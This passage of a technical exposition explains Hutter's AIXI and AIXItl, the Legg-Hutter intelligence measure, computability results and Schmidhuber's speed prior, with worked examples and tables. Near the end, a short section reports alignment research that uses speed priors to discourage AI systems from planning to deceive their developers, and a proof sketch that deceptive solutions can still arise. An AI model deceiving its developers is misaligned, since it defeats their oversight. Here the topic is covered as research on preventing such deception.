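Suppose that only two programs are consistent with the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. The agent has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments and reveals nothing about which one is real. Action b gives a reward of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so taking it once reveals which environment is real.

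If the agent takes action a at every step, it earns 0.5m over m steps. If it tries b first, it has a 0.8 probability of being in the first environment, where it earns nothing in that step and returns to a for the other m − 1 steps. It has a 0.2 probability of being in the second environment, where it continues with b and earns m. The expected total is 0.8 · 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2m, or 0.6m − 0.4.

| Horizon m | a throughout | b first |
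|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

The agent therefore explores when m exceeds 4, and it does so immediately because each step of delay would lower its expected total reward by 0.1. The formula has no explicit term for exploration. Trying b is worthwhile only because each maximum comes after the sum over the preceding percept, so the agent can choose its second action using what the first one revealed. If it had to fix all its actions in advance, b would earn only 0.2 per step on average and a would always be better.

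If the second program is d bits longer than the first, the agent explores once the horizon m exceeds 2^d steps. With a difference of 20 bits, it needs a horizon of more than a million steps. The same threshold applies to a geometric discount, in which each reward counts a fixed fraction γ of the one before, with 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is less than 2^7 = 128, so with a difference of seven bits the agent would never try b, even if b would always have given twice the reward of a.

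### What AIXI assumes

The formula rests on five assumptions:

- The environment is computable. This still allows for chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. Coin tosses qualify, since the rule that each side has probability 1/2 is easy to compute. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, notes that there is no evidence that the physical universe violates this assumption.
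- The agent is separate from the environment. Hutter models them as two Turing machines that exchange actions and percepts on shared tapes. Each also has a private work tape that the other can't access. (Critics consider this a fault, since a real agent's computer is part of its world.)
- Reward is an input. The environment determines it, and the agent has no other goal. Hutter expects that people will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what is good. A reward signal can also convey a goal to an agent that doesn't understand language, much as treats do for a dog, though other critics argue that reward is the wrong target.
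- Somebody has chosen a horizon or a discount. Hutter calls the horizon the only non-trivial parameter and expects the choice of reference machine to matter only slightly. An infinite horizon would be ideal, but without a discount the total reward may then have no limit. One solution is to give the reward in cycle k a weight of 1/k^2. The total stays finite, and the agent looks ahead about as far as it is old.
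- Computing is free and takes no time. With only two actions and two percepts, a horizon of 20 cycles already gives 4^20, or about a trillion, possible futures. For each of them AIXI has to add up the weights of infinitely many programs. Hutter himself has far larger sets of percepts in mind, such as all strings of 2^16 bits.

### What Hutter proved

Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors also applies to AIXI, with 0.69 K(μ) plus a constant in place of 0.35 K(μ), where μ is now the true environment. But the bound covers only predictions of the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. In the example, an agent that always takes action a predicts every percept correctly but never learns what reward b gives, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a good choice of actions. Hutter found no useful bound on lost reward that depends on K(μ) alone.

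In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved two weaker guarantees that apply to any finite or countable class of environments containing the true one. The agent gives each environment in the class a positive weight and maximizes the weighted average of its expected rewards. AIXI is the case in which the class contains all computable environments and the weights come from the universal prior.

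Pareto optimality, the first guarantee, means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The proof is short. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, because all the weights are positive, but the agent already has the highest possible average. The theorem needs no further condition on the class. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent, but later proofs showed that it is a weak guarantee.

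He also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which limits how much another policy can gain in some environments relative to what it loses in others. With a horizon of 3, the agent in the example takes action *a* at every step. A policy that tries *b* first would lose 0.5 in the first environment and gain 1.5 in the second, which is three times the loss. Under the theorem, the gain can be at most four times the loss, because the first environment has four times the weight of the second.

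The second guarantee concerns learning. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a class if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the horizon grows. He proved that if a class has any self-optimizing policy, the agent that maximizes the weighted average is also self-optimizing for that class. In the two-environment class, trying b once and then taking the better action is self-optimizing. It loses 0.5 in the first environment and nothing in the second, so its average loss per cycle tends to zero.

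Hutter's proof also limits the agent's total loss in each environment. This loss is at most the weighted average loss of any other policy, divided by the environment's weight. The policy that tries b once has an average loss of 0.8 · 0.5, or 0.4, and dividing this by the second environment's weight of 0.2 gives a bound of 2. With a horizon of 4, the agent loses exactly 2 in the second environment if it resolves the tie in favour of a. The bound is much weaker under a universal prior, because an environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 10^-30, and dividing by this weight multiplies the average loss by 10^30.

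This first version of the theorem also requires a separate policy for each horizon, chosen in advance. A second version, with discounted rewards, covers a single policy as the number of time steps grows. Its condition is harder to check because the agent's own actions shape the history it has to recover from. In practice, this means showing that good policies exist after every possible series of past actions.

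Hutter applies the theorem mainly to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the current observation and action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state again and again, so no mistake is permanent. A simple policy for this case acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles (10,000 out of a million), estimates the probabilities from what it has seen and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Its average loss shrinks in proportion to m^(-1/3), so the condition of the theorem holds. With discounting, the effective horizon must also grow without limit. It does under the weights 1/k^2 but not under a geometric discount, as the agent that never tries b illustrates.

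The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition. For example, the first action might determine every later reward. In one environment, action a leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and action b leads to 0, while in another the rewards are swapped. Both environments are computable, but no policy can do well in both. Hutter therefore states that no universal model, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general. The positive results apply to agents whose mixture is restricted to a suitable class of environments. *Universal Intelligence* goes further, citing a proof that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can.

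Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster in terms of interaction cycles. This was his main claim about AIXI, but it was never a theorem. He also mentioned that AIXI could be regarded as optimal by construction, since it maximizes expected reward under a prior he considered reasonable. This is the sense in which AIXI can be called optimal without further conditions, but the claim is only as convincing as the prior.

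### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same weighted average into a definition of intelligence. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^-K(μ) · V(π, μ) over all environments μ in E,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The set E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. With this restriction they need no horizon or discount, which would otherwise be a free parameter in the definition. A geometric discount of 0.95, for example, would measure only how well agents plan about 20 cycles ahead.

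They illustrate the measure with a series of agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and the rules of chess have a low weight. If the rules took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2^-1000 to the score. An agent that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

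More memory and foresight raise the score further. In one environment, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from the previous one, so it has to remember what it did last. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each cycle, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. Climbing and sliding earn about five times as much as resting for the same two cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

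AIXI has the highest possible score, but this isn't independent evidence of its intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of policies that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. No one can calculate a given agent's score, because K is incomputable, and a practical test could only sample some of the environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would rank, but suggest that humans may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from the senses.

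### How far AIXI is from being computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever reference machine one chooses. The incomputable sum in AIXI's formula doesn't prove this by itself, since there could have been another way to compute the actions. If some program did compute them, one could build a computable environment that runs the same program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle.

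AIXI would never deviate, so it would always receive 0 and gradually learn to expect 0 from its actions. But this environment has some weight w in the prior, and that weight never falls below w because the environment predicts every percept correctly. The expected reward per cycle from deviating is therefore at least w. Eventually AIXI expects less than w from continuing as before, so it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

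Leike and Hutter also determine how incomputable AIXI is. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the help a computer would need to solve them. At level 1, an ordinary program gives the right answer and stops. At level 2, a program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the right one, but in general nobody can tell when it is close enough. The question of whether a given program ever stops is at level 2, because one can answer "no" while running the program and change the answer to "yes" if it stops.

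Leike and Hutter call problems at level 2 limit computable. A computer can't solve problems beyond this level even by revising its answer endlessly. It would need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers them at once. Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research.

The following table gives the levels that they prove sufficient. The last column is for a policy whose value is always within a chosen margin ε of the best.

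| Agent | Best policy | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI as first defined, with discounting and no end to its life | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI as redefined by Leike and Hutter, with no end to its life | 3 | 2 |
| An agent that knows its computable environment | 2 | 1 |

They also show that, for some reference machines, the original AIXI with discounting does not reach level 2, even within a margin. They don't prove this for every machine.

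Ties are one source of difficulty. If two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, a program that approximates the values might obtain 0.49 and 0.48, then 0.4998 and 0.4999, and never establish whether they are equal or slightly different. The choice between equal actions doesn't matter, but a program that must follow a fixed rule for ties has to determine whether there is one. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best avoids the problem and lowers the level by one. The margin can shrink towards zero over the agent's life, so the agent loses little value.

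The other difficulty comes from programs that stop producing percepts, which Leike and Hutter interpret as the end of the environment. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the second action.

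Leike and Hutter's definition also counts the rewards the agent receives before the end. This corrects the choice and makes the agent easier to approximate, because looking further ahead can now only add to the expected reward. With this definition, a version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable within any chosen margin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit-computable agent based on an algorithm called BayesExp. This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, which roughly means that its shortfall against the best policy from its current situation tends to zero when averaged over time.

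Limit computability is not enough for a usable program. One can stop the calculation at any time and take the current answer, but there is no general way to tell how good that answer is. A working agent has to act at a definite moment, so Hutter's AIXItl sets limits on time and program length in advance.

### How researchers use AIXI now

Researchers use AIXI mainly as an upper limit against which to compare other systems. A recent example is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter. It discusses how AI might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), with AIXI as the end point of the scale. It defines AGI as roughly the level of a median human, and ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard for ASI, it suggests tens of thousands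 of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to place AGI, ASI and AIXI on a single scale, with ASI well above AGI and AIXI at the maximum. They don't calculate any scores and say they don't use the measure literally. Their working definitions rely on comparisons with people, so the formula supports the idea of a continuous scale but can't determine where a given system lies on it.

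They also explain how to compare AIXI fairly with a language model. AIXI is a method of learning and a trained model is the result of one, so the fair comparison is either between AIXI and the model's architecture and training procedure together, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has received the same training data. A specialized system may still do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the tests approach the full range of computable tasks.

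A more ambitious use is to explain why current training methods work. A language model learns to predict text, and better prediction allows better compression. Genewein and colleagues describe this training as an approximation of universal prediction with limited resources. They cite work suggesting that a sufficiently good predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with planning added. On this view, the current approach might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle.

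Genewein and colleagues consider these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments concern what a large enough model could represent and learn in principle, while current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine.

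## AIXItl: AIXI with limits on time and program length

AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI. In each cycle it runs a large set of programs of at most l bits for at most t steps each, and takes the action of the program that guarantees the highest reward. Hutter constructs it in the computational part of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He assumes that some program of reasonable length and speed can act intelligently, which he considers the basis of all AI research. He then looks for an algorithm that does at least as well as any such program, even if nobody knows which program it is.

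### Why one can't run AIXI for a while and stop

With a fixed horizon, one can approximate the value of each action from below by running more and more environment programs for longer and adding up their weighted rewards. Suppose that after a day of computing, action a has reached 0.30 and action b 0.20. One 3-bit program, with a weight of 1/8, has output a reward of 0 for a and is still computing the reward for b. If it outputs a reward of 1, the value of b rises to 0.325, making b the better action. If it never outputs a reward, a may remain better. There is no general way to tell which will happen, and Hutter adds that the approximation converges extremely slowly.

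### Why a time limit on environments is not enough

Another plan is to keep AIXI's formula but count only environments of at most l bits that take at most t steps to compute. This makes the prior computable. If the agent has A possible actions and P possible percepts and looks h cycles ahead, Hutter puts the cost of one decision on the order of

(A · P)^h · 2^l · t steps.

Hutter expects this agent to do better than any agent that assumes a single environment within the limits and plans by going through all possible futures. It takes about 2^l times as long as such an agent. But beating such agents is a poor standard, because the limits apply to the environment and don't speed up the planning. The rules of chess are quick to compute, but with about 30 legal moves per turn, looking ahead ten moves by each side means examining 900^10, or about 3.5 × 10^29, continuations. A brute-force player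 with a reasonable amount of time sees only a few moves ahead and plays badly. He therefore considers this approach useless in practice even without the factor 2^l.

The same approach does work for predicting a sequence of bits, where the agent has nothing to plan because its output doesn't affect what comes next.

### Programs that rate themselves

Hutter's solution is to put the limits on policies instead of environments. A candidate program may choose its actions by any method, including shortcuts that avoid a full search. In each cycle k it outputs an action and a rating w_k, its estimate of the reward it will earn from then until the horizon. It can store information from earlier cycles, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history each time. It must also be able to continue from a history of actions it would not have chosen, because other programs may have chosen them.

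The ideal rating of a program p is its expected reward under the universal prior,

V_k(p) = the sum of 2^-l(q) · (the reward p would earn in q until the horizon) over all environment programs q consistent with the history.

This value is incomputable, so Hutter requires only that the rating never exceed it. He calls p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if w_k ≤ V_k(p) in every cycle k and for every possible history. When rewards can't be negative, a rating of 0 is always valid.

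Lower bounds on V_k(p) are provable because one can run some of the environment programs for a limited time and add up the rewards found, and the remaining programs can only increase the sum. Hutter uses this to argue that good candidates exist. For each number i, one candidate approximates AIXI's value for i steps, then outputs the best action found and the value reached. According to Hutter, a proof of VA exists for each of these candidates, and their ratings approach the highest possible value as i grows.

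A program can also check its own rating in every cycle and output 0 whenever the check fails. VA is then easy to prove for the whole program, because the proof only has to show that the program contains such a check.

### The algorithm step by step

The user chooses t, l and a maximum proof length l_P, together with a formal axiom system. The setup phase has three steps:

1. Go through all bit strings of length l_P and check whether each one is a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep the programs for which it is. (HSEARCH also enumerates proofs, but does so while it works on the problem.)
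2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If the program produces no output within t steps of a cycle, the timer stops it and substitutes a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.

The agent then starts to interact with the environment and repeats three more steps in every cycle:

4. Run all the surviving programs on the history, continuing from their notes.
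5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
6. Receive the next percept and pass it to all the programs.

Hutter calls this a best vote, in contrast to methods that follow a weighted majority of programs. A single program with a high rating determines the action, even if all the others recommend something else.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and for which there is a proof of VA(p) no longer than l_P.

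Hutter uses this phrase to mean that, in every cycle and after every possible history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as p's. AIXItl's rating is the rating of the program it selects, so the theorem follows directly from the selection rule. Two ordinary candidates may not be comparable in this way, because each may have the higher rating after different histories.

The theorem therefore compares ratings, and a program's rating may be far below the reward it would earn. Suppose the horizon covers the next ten games of a board game, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. The candidates are as follows, with all values scaled so that the weights of the remaining environments add up to 1.

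| Candidate | Expected reward V | Rating w | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays by rules of thumb that usually win | 8 | 2 | Runs in every cycle but is not selected |
| Forces a draw in every game | 5 | 4 | Selected |
| Plays badly and always outputs 10 | 1 | 10 | Removed in the setup phase, because VA is false |
| Plays very well, but the proof of VA is too long | 9 | 8 | Removed in the setup phase |

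The first program wins most of its games, but within t steps it can prove a reward of only 2. The second program plays a less successful strategy whose results are easier to prove. AIXItl follows the second program and has an expected reward of 5 instead of 8. This is consistent with the theorem, because the second program's proven reward of 4 is higher than the first program's 2. With a larger t, the first program might prove a reward above 4 and be selected. The fourth program would be selected if the user had allowed longer proofs.

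Hutter acknowledges both problems. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, any policy can find good actions without justifying them in some way. But he accepts that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a good estimate of V in reasonable time.

A high rating also refers to what a program would earn if it stayed in control until the horizon, but AIXItl selects a program again in every cycle. Suppose a program gives up its reward in this cycle to earn 10 in the next, and rates itself at 10. In the next cycle it may output a rating of only 0.5, which is still valid because ratings may be too low. Another program with a rating of 1 then takes over and may earn only 1. Every rating was valid, but AIXItl gave up the first cycle's reward and never received the 10.

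Hutter describes a related difficulty in chess, where it is usually hard to continue another player's strategy mid-game and better to replace a player between games. He expects few problems in environments of independent episodes, but the theorem doesn't require such an environment.

### What AIXItl costs

The computing time per cycle is on the order of 2^l · t. With l = 100, AIXItl runs up to 1.3 × 10^30 programs in every cycle. If t is 1,000 steps, a supercomputer that executes 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 million years for a single action. Programs of 100 bits are also too short to do anything very intelligent, and every additional bit doubles the time.

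Hutter gives the setup time as O(l_P^2 · 2^l_P), which he obtains by counting proofs as he does for HSEARCH. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it as O(L · 2^L), where L, like l_P, is the maximum proof length. Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), also omits the square. He had added it by December 2000 and kept it in later versions.

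For proofs of 1,000 bits, ignoring the constants hidden by the O() notation, Hutter's later figure is about 10^307 steps and Schmidhuber's is about 10^304. This difference of a factor of 1,000 has no practical importance because 2^1000 alone is about 10^301.

The setup phase normally takes far longer than everything that follows, because l_P must be considerably larger than l. A proof about a program has to contain a description of that program. If l is 100, l_P is 1,000 and t is a billion steps, AIXItl could act for about 10^268 cycles before it had spent as long acting as it spent on setup.

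By contrast, the code of AIXItl is short. It consists of a fixed part and about log(l · t · l_P) bits that store the three limits. In this example, the limits take about 47 bits.

### Which resources are limited

The limit t applies to each candidate separately. AIXItl as a whole may take 2^l times as long, so it doesn't belong to the class of programs the theorem compares it with. Hutter would have preferred an agent that stays within t steps and is at least as intelligent as every other program that does so, but he says that such an agent may not exist. The setup phase takes place before the first cycle and doesn't count toward t.

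AIXItl has no separate limit on working memory. Hutter's report of December 2000 describes the rival agents as limited in time t and "space l", but in the construction l is the length of the program. A candidate program can fill up to t new memory cells in each cycle and keep them for later cycles, and AIXItl has to store what all the candidates keep.

The user chooses t, l, l_P and the horizon, and the theorem holds for any choice. AIXItl can't allocate more time to difficult actions and less to easy ones. It also doesn't prefer a fast candidate to a slow one with the same rating, as long as both finish within t steps. The model assumes that the environment waits for each action, but a physical environment would keep changing during a 40-million-year computation.

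Hutter uses encrypted messages to illustrate how much the limits matter. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number that is the product of two large primes, but decrypting it requires the primes. Decryption is easy for AIXI, because a short program can find the primes by trying all possible factors, and AIXI's computing takes no time. Such a program would run far beyond any reasonable t for AIXItl. A program that already contained the primes would be fast enough, and a long enough setup phase could in theory find them, but Hutter notes that no practical setup time would suffice.

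In his report of December 2000, Hutter stated that AIXItl behaves more and more like AIXI as t, l and l_P increase. In the later text, he says only that he expects this "in some sense".

### Is AIXItl only brute force with a proof attached?

An obvious objection is that AIXItl contains no idea of how to find a good policy. If a suitable program exists within the limits, AIXItl includes it only because it considers every program and every proof up to a certain length. Hutter says that if the AI problem has a computable solution, AIXItl is, roughly speaking, such a solution. If the objection is right, we learn little about intelligence from his claim, because an exhaustive search will find anything in the set it searches.

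Hutter concedes a good deal of this. He compares the method to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare, and calls the idea of running all programs elementary and well known. He also describes the proof search as blind and exhaustive, and says that in this respect AIXItl is inferior to human thinking, though only in computing time and not in the quality of its actions. (Schmidhuber further objects that AIXItl's proof searcher can't improve itself.)

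Hutter considers the criterion for selecting a program to be the new part of AIXItl. Levin search would have to test each policy, but AIXItl can use proved ratings to compare policies without trying them out. This is a real contribution, although the board game example shows that the criterion can reject the better policy.

His more general reply is that he has reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions". He admits that this may look like moving the problem to a different level and that it offers no practical solution. But he argues that other general systems either make stronger assumptions about the environment or have not been shown to be universally optimal. He also argues that a formal theory is often a great step forward even if nobody can compute its results.

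This reply is more convincing for some problems than for others. Hutter discusses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of towns. This problem is already purely computational, so there is nothing left to reduce, and Hutter accepts that AIXI does not help to solve it without an efficient approximation. His other example is an agent that has to paint pictures a particular person will like. Nobody can write down the function this agent should maximize, but the person can reward each picture. The reply is much stronger here, because Hutter's framework supplies a definition that was missing.

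Hutter suggests replacing the enumeration with genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers, but expects that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. HSEARCH can remove the factor in theory, but it introduces an even larger additive constant. In December 2000, Hutter was still fairly hopeful that a direct implementation of AIXItl could work in toy environments, because researchers had successfully applied Levin search, which has the same factor 2^l.

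Hutter also raises a more fundamental doubt about his own reply. Evolution has done an enormous amount of computation, and some of the results may be stored in human genes and guide how people reason. If intelligence depends on this information, a short general algorithm might take far too long to rediscover it. One could copy the information from genes or brains into an AI system, but it would then be impossible in principle to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

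## The speed prior: counting computing time against a hypothesis

Schmidhuber's speed prior assumes that data are less probable the longer they take to compute. This is an assumption about the world, whereas AIXItl limits the programs that choose the agent's actions. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that Solomonoff's universal prior M gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Under M, a 20-bit program counts as a simple explanation even if it runs for a trillion years before it prints the first observation. He thinks this doesn't match what people mean by simplicity.

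### Why slow worlds might be improbable

Solomonoff's theory allows for chance, but Schmidhuber assumes that a deterministic computation produces everything anyone observes. He gives the full argument in his 2000 report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he imagines a "Great Programmer" who simulates all possible universes.

A programmer with limited resources would choose the fastest way of computing everything. An observer inside one of the computed universes can infer that the resources were sufficient to compute its history so far, but not how much longer the computation will continue. Schmidhuber finds it reasonable to assume that the more resources a computation needs, the less likely the programmer is to run it. He therefore postulates that the total probability of all data the fastest method can't compute within t steps is inversely proportional to t. For example, if the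 data that need more than a thousand steps have a total probability of 1/1,000, those that need more than a million have a total probability of 1/1,000,000.

### FAST and the formula

The fastest method is an algorithm called FAST. Like SEARCH, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps in phase i, but it writes down every output instead of looking for a solution. Like Levin search, it is as fast as the best program for each sequence, up to a constant factor. By contrast, a program that lists all strings in order of length reaches a row of n 1s only after about 2^n strings.

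Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the probability. The speed prior is

S(x) = the sum of 2^-i · S_i(x) over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^-l(p) over all programs p that print an output beginning with x in phase i. Suppose a 3-bit program takes 4 steps to print x. It first gets 4 steps in phase 5, where it contributes 2^-5 · 2^-3, or 1/256. It contributes 1/512 in phase 6, 1/1,024 in phase 7 and so on, which adds up to 1/128.

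One can also sample from S with Schmidhuber's GUESS algorithm, which uses coin tosses. The user tosses a coin until heads comes up, and if this takes i tosses, the time limit is 2^i steps. Further tosses supply the bits of a program, and the limit halves each time the machine reads a new bit. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber used a very similar procedure to find the weights of small neural networks. He reports that these networks generalized far better than conventionally trained ones on several toy problems.

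### How the ranking of explanations changes

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program of length l that prints x in t steps contributes 2^-2l / t to S(x), up to a constant factor. Length counts twice because a longer program has a lower weight within each phase and also gets a smaller share of the phase's time. They propose a variant in which length counts only once:

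S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-l(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each term equals 2^-(l + log t), and the smallest possible value of l + log t is Levin's Kt.

The following table compares a short, slow program with two longer, faster ones that print the same data. The slow program takes 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, and the longer ones each take 2^10, or about a thousand.

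| Program | Weight in M | Weight in S | Weight in S_Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 2^40 steps | 2^-20 | 2^-80 | 2^-60 |
| 30 bits, 2^10 steps | 2^-30 | 2^-70 | 2^-40 |
| 45 bits, 2^10 steps | 2^-45 | 2^-100 | 2^-55 |

Under M, the slow program has 1,024 times the weight of the 30-bit one. Under S, the 30-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of the slow one, and under S_Kt it has about a million times the weight. The 45-bit program has 32 times the weight of the slow program under S_Kt, but only about a millionth of its weight under S. To keep the same weight, a program that is one bit longer must run four times as fast under S, but only twice as fast under S_Kt.

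Filan and colleagues also prove that S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate and that much slower programs lose their influence on the prediction as the data grow, though this may take a very large amount of data. If a 100-bit program prints n bits in n steps and the slower programs need n^2 steps, the proof limits the slower programs' combined weight to 2^100 / n times that of the fast program. This limit doesn't guarantee that the fast program outweighs the slower ones until there are more than 10^30 bits of data.

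### What becomes computable, and at what cost

With M, a program that is still running may always add its full weight later, but a calculation of S can be stopped with a known limit on the error. After k phases of FAST, all later phases together can add at most 2^-k, so seven phases are enough to calculate S(x) to within 0.01. By Filan and colleagues' count, this takes 1,538 steps. Their limit for S_Kt is weaker, at 2/(k + 1), because there are very many long programs and some of them may be fast. The same accuracy requires 199 phases, or about 3 × 10^62 steps.

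A margin of 0.01 is useless for long data, whose probability is itself tiny. To keep the error small relative to S(x), one may need about 2n phases for a string of n bits, and therefore on the order of 2^2n steps. For 100 bits, 2^200 is about 10^60. For S_Kt, the number of phases can itself be on the order of 2^n. With only ten bits, this already means about 2^1024, or 10^308, steps. (These figures omit constants and smaller factors.)

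These are upper bounds, so a faster algorithm might exist, but Filan and colleagues prove that no program can approximate either prior in polynomial time, which means within a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n, such as n^3. The proof resembles the one for AIXI's incomputability. Such a program could be used to generate a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability. The sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, and both priors provably learn to predict such sequences. This contradicts the way the sequence was built, which makes the program's prediction wrong at every bit.

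Prediction takes less computing time if the data come from a program that runs in polynomial time. Predicting the next bit then takes polynomial time with S and exponential time with S_Kt.

### How well the speed priors predict

If a program computes deterministic data in polynomial time, the number of errors made in predicting the first n bits with either speed prior grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose a 100-bit program prints those n bits in n^2 steps. The bounds in Filan and colleagues' proofs, and the corresponding bound for M, then give the following maximum numbers of errors.

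| Prior | First million bits | First trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| M | 139 | 139 |
| S_Kt | 194 | 249 |
| S | 333 | 388 |

The speed priors therefore perform nearly as well as M on such data, although their bounds keep growing slowly.

When chance is involved, there is a bound for S_Kt but not for S. It applies if some program can compute the true probabilities in polynomial time, at least up to a constant factor. Let L be the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows these probabilities. The predictor based on S_Kt makes at most

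2D + 2√(L · D)

more errors, where D grows in proportion to log n. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Over a million tosses, the informed predictor always guesses heads and makes about 100,000 errors. If D is simply the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8, the bound allows about 2,400 more. But D also contains a constant that depends on the source of the data and may be large.

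The proof fails for S because a program's length reduces its weight twice. A program for random data must contain a record of the chance events, and the best record of data with probability μ(x) has about log(1/μ(x)) bits. Before the reduction for running time, such a program has a weight of roughly μ(x) in S_Kt but μ(x)² in S. For a million fair coin tosses, the weight in S is smaller by a factor of 2^1,000,000. Filan and colleagues suspect that S has no comparable bound for random data, but they haven't proved it. Schmidhuber's bounds cover only data drawn from S or from a distribution that S dominates, meaning that S gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it.

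S_Kt predicts well even when chance is involved, but the known algorithms for it are too slow to be practical. S takes less time to compute, but nobody has shown that it predicts well when chance is involved. Filan and colleagues also leave open whether the error bounds can be improved and where the true computing times lie between polynomial time and their upper bounds.

They compare S_Kt with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. Unlike S_Kt, Vovk's method requires the user to set a limit in advance on how long the probabilities may take to compute, and it can fail if the true source needs more time.

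An agent can use the speed prior as well. Schmidhuber calls the version of AIXI with S in place of M "AIS", and states that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if S dominates them. This doesn't reduce the cost of planning. (A Gödel machine can take the speed prior as an axiom about its environment.)

### A later use of the name in AI alignment

Researchers who try to keep AI systems from pursuing unintended goals also use the term "speed prior" more loosely, to mean a penalty on computing time during training. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) describes the hope that the fastest program for a task would spend no time planning to deceive its developers. The post acknowledges that many of the arguments lack formal proofs.

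The post reports that a Turing machine's running time can't define a prior by itself and that a simplicity term is also necessary, which Schmidhuber's formula includes. The post also cites a proof sketch that counts against the hope of avoiding deception. If deception is possible on some task in a set, one can construct a task for which the smallest circuit that solves it is deceptive.

### Is our world cheap to compute?

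Schmidhuber says no physical evidence contradicts the idea of a universe computed by a deterministic program. Even if this is right, such a program could be extremely slow. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagined a Great Programmer who runs all possible universes, but measured simplicity by program length alone. The limit on computing time is a separate assumption that he added later.

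Serious Science's lecture *Speed Prior* supports the prior with an analogy. Most files on a personal computer take microseconds to compute, a few take hours and very few take days. But this pattern reflects how long people are willing to wait for a computation, so it isn't evidence about physics.

The assumption would be more convincing if its predictions came true. Schmidhuber makes four:

- The universe will not become many times older than it is. The probability that it will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^-n, or about one in a thousand for n = 10. This assumes that its early states are not much harder to compute than later ones.
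- Apparent randomness, such as the timing of radioactive beta decay, comes from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. The digits of π are an example of such output.
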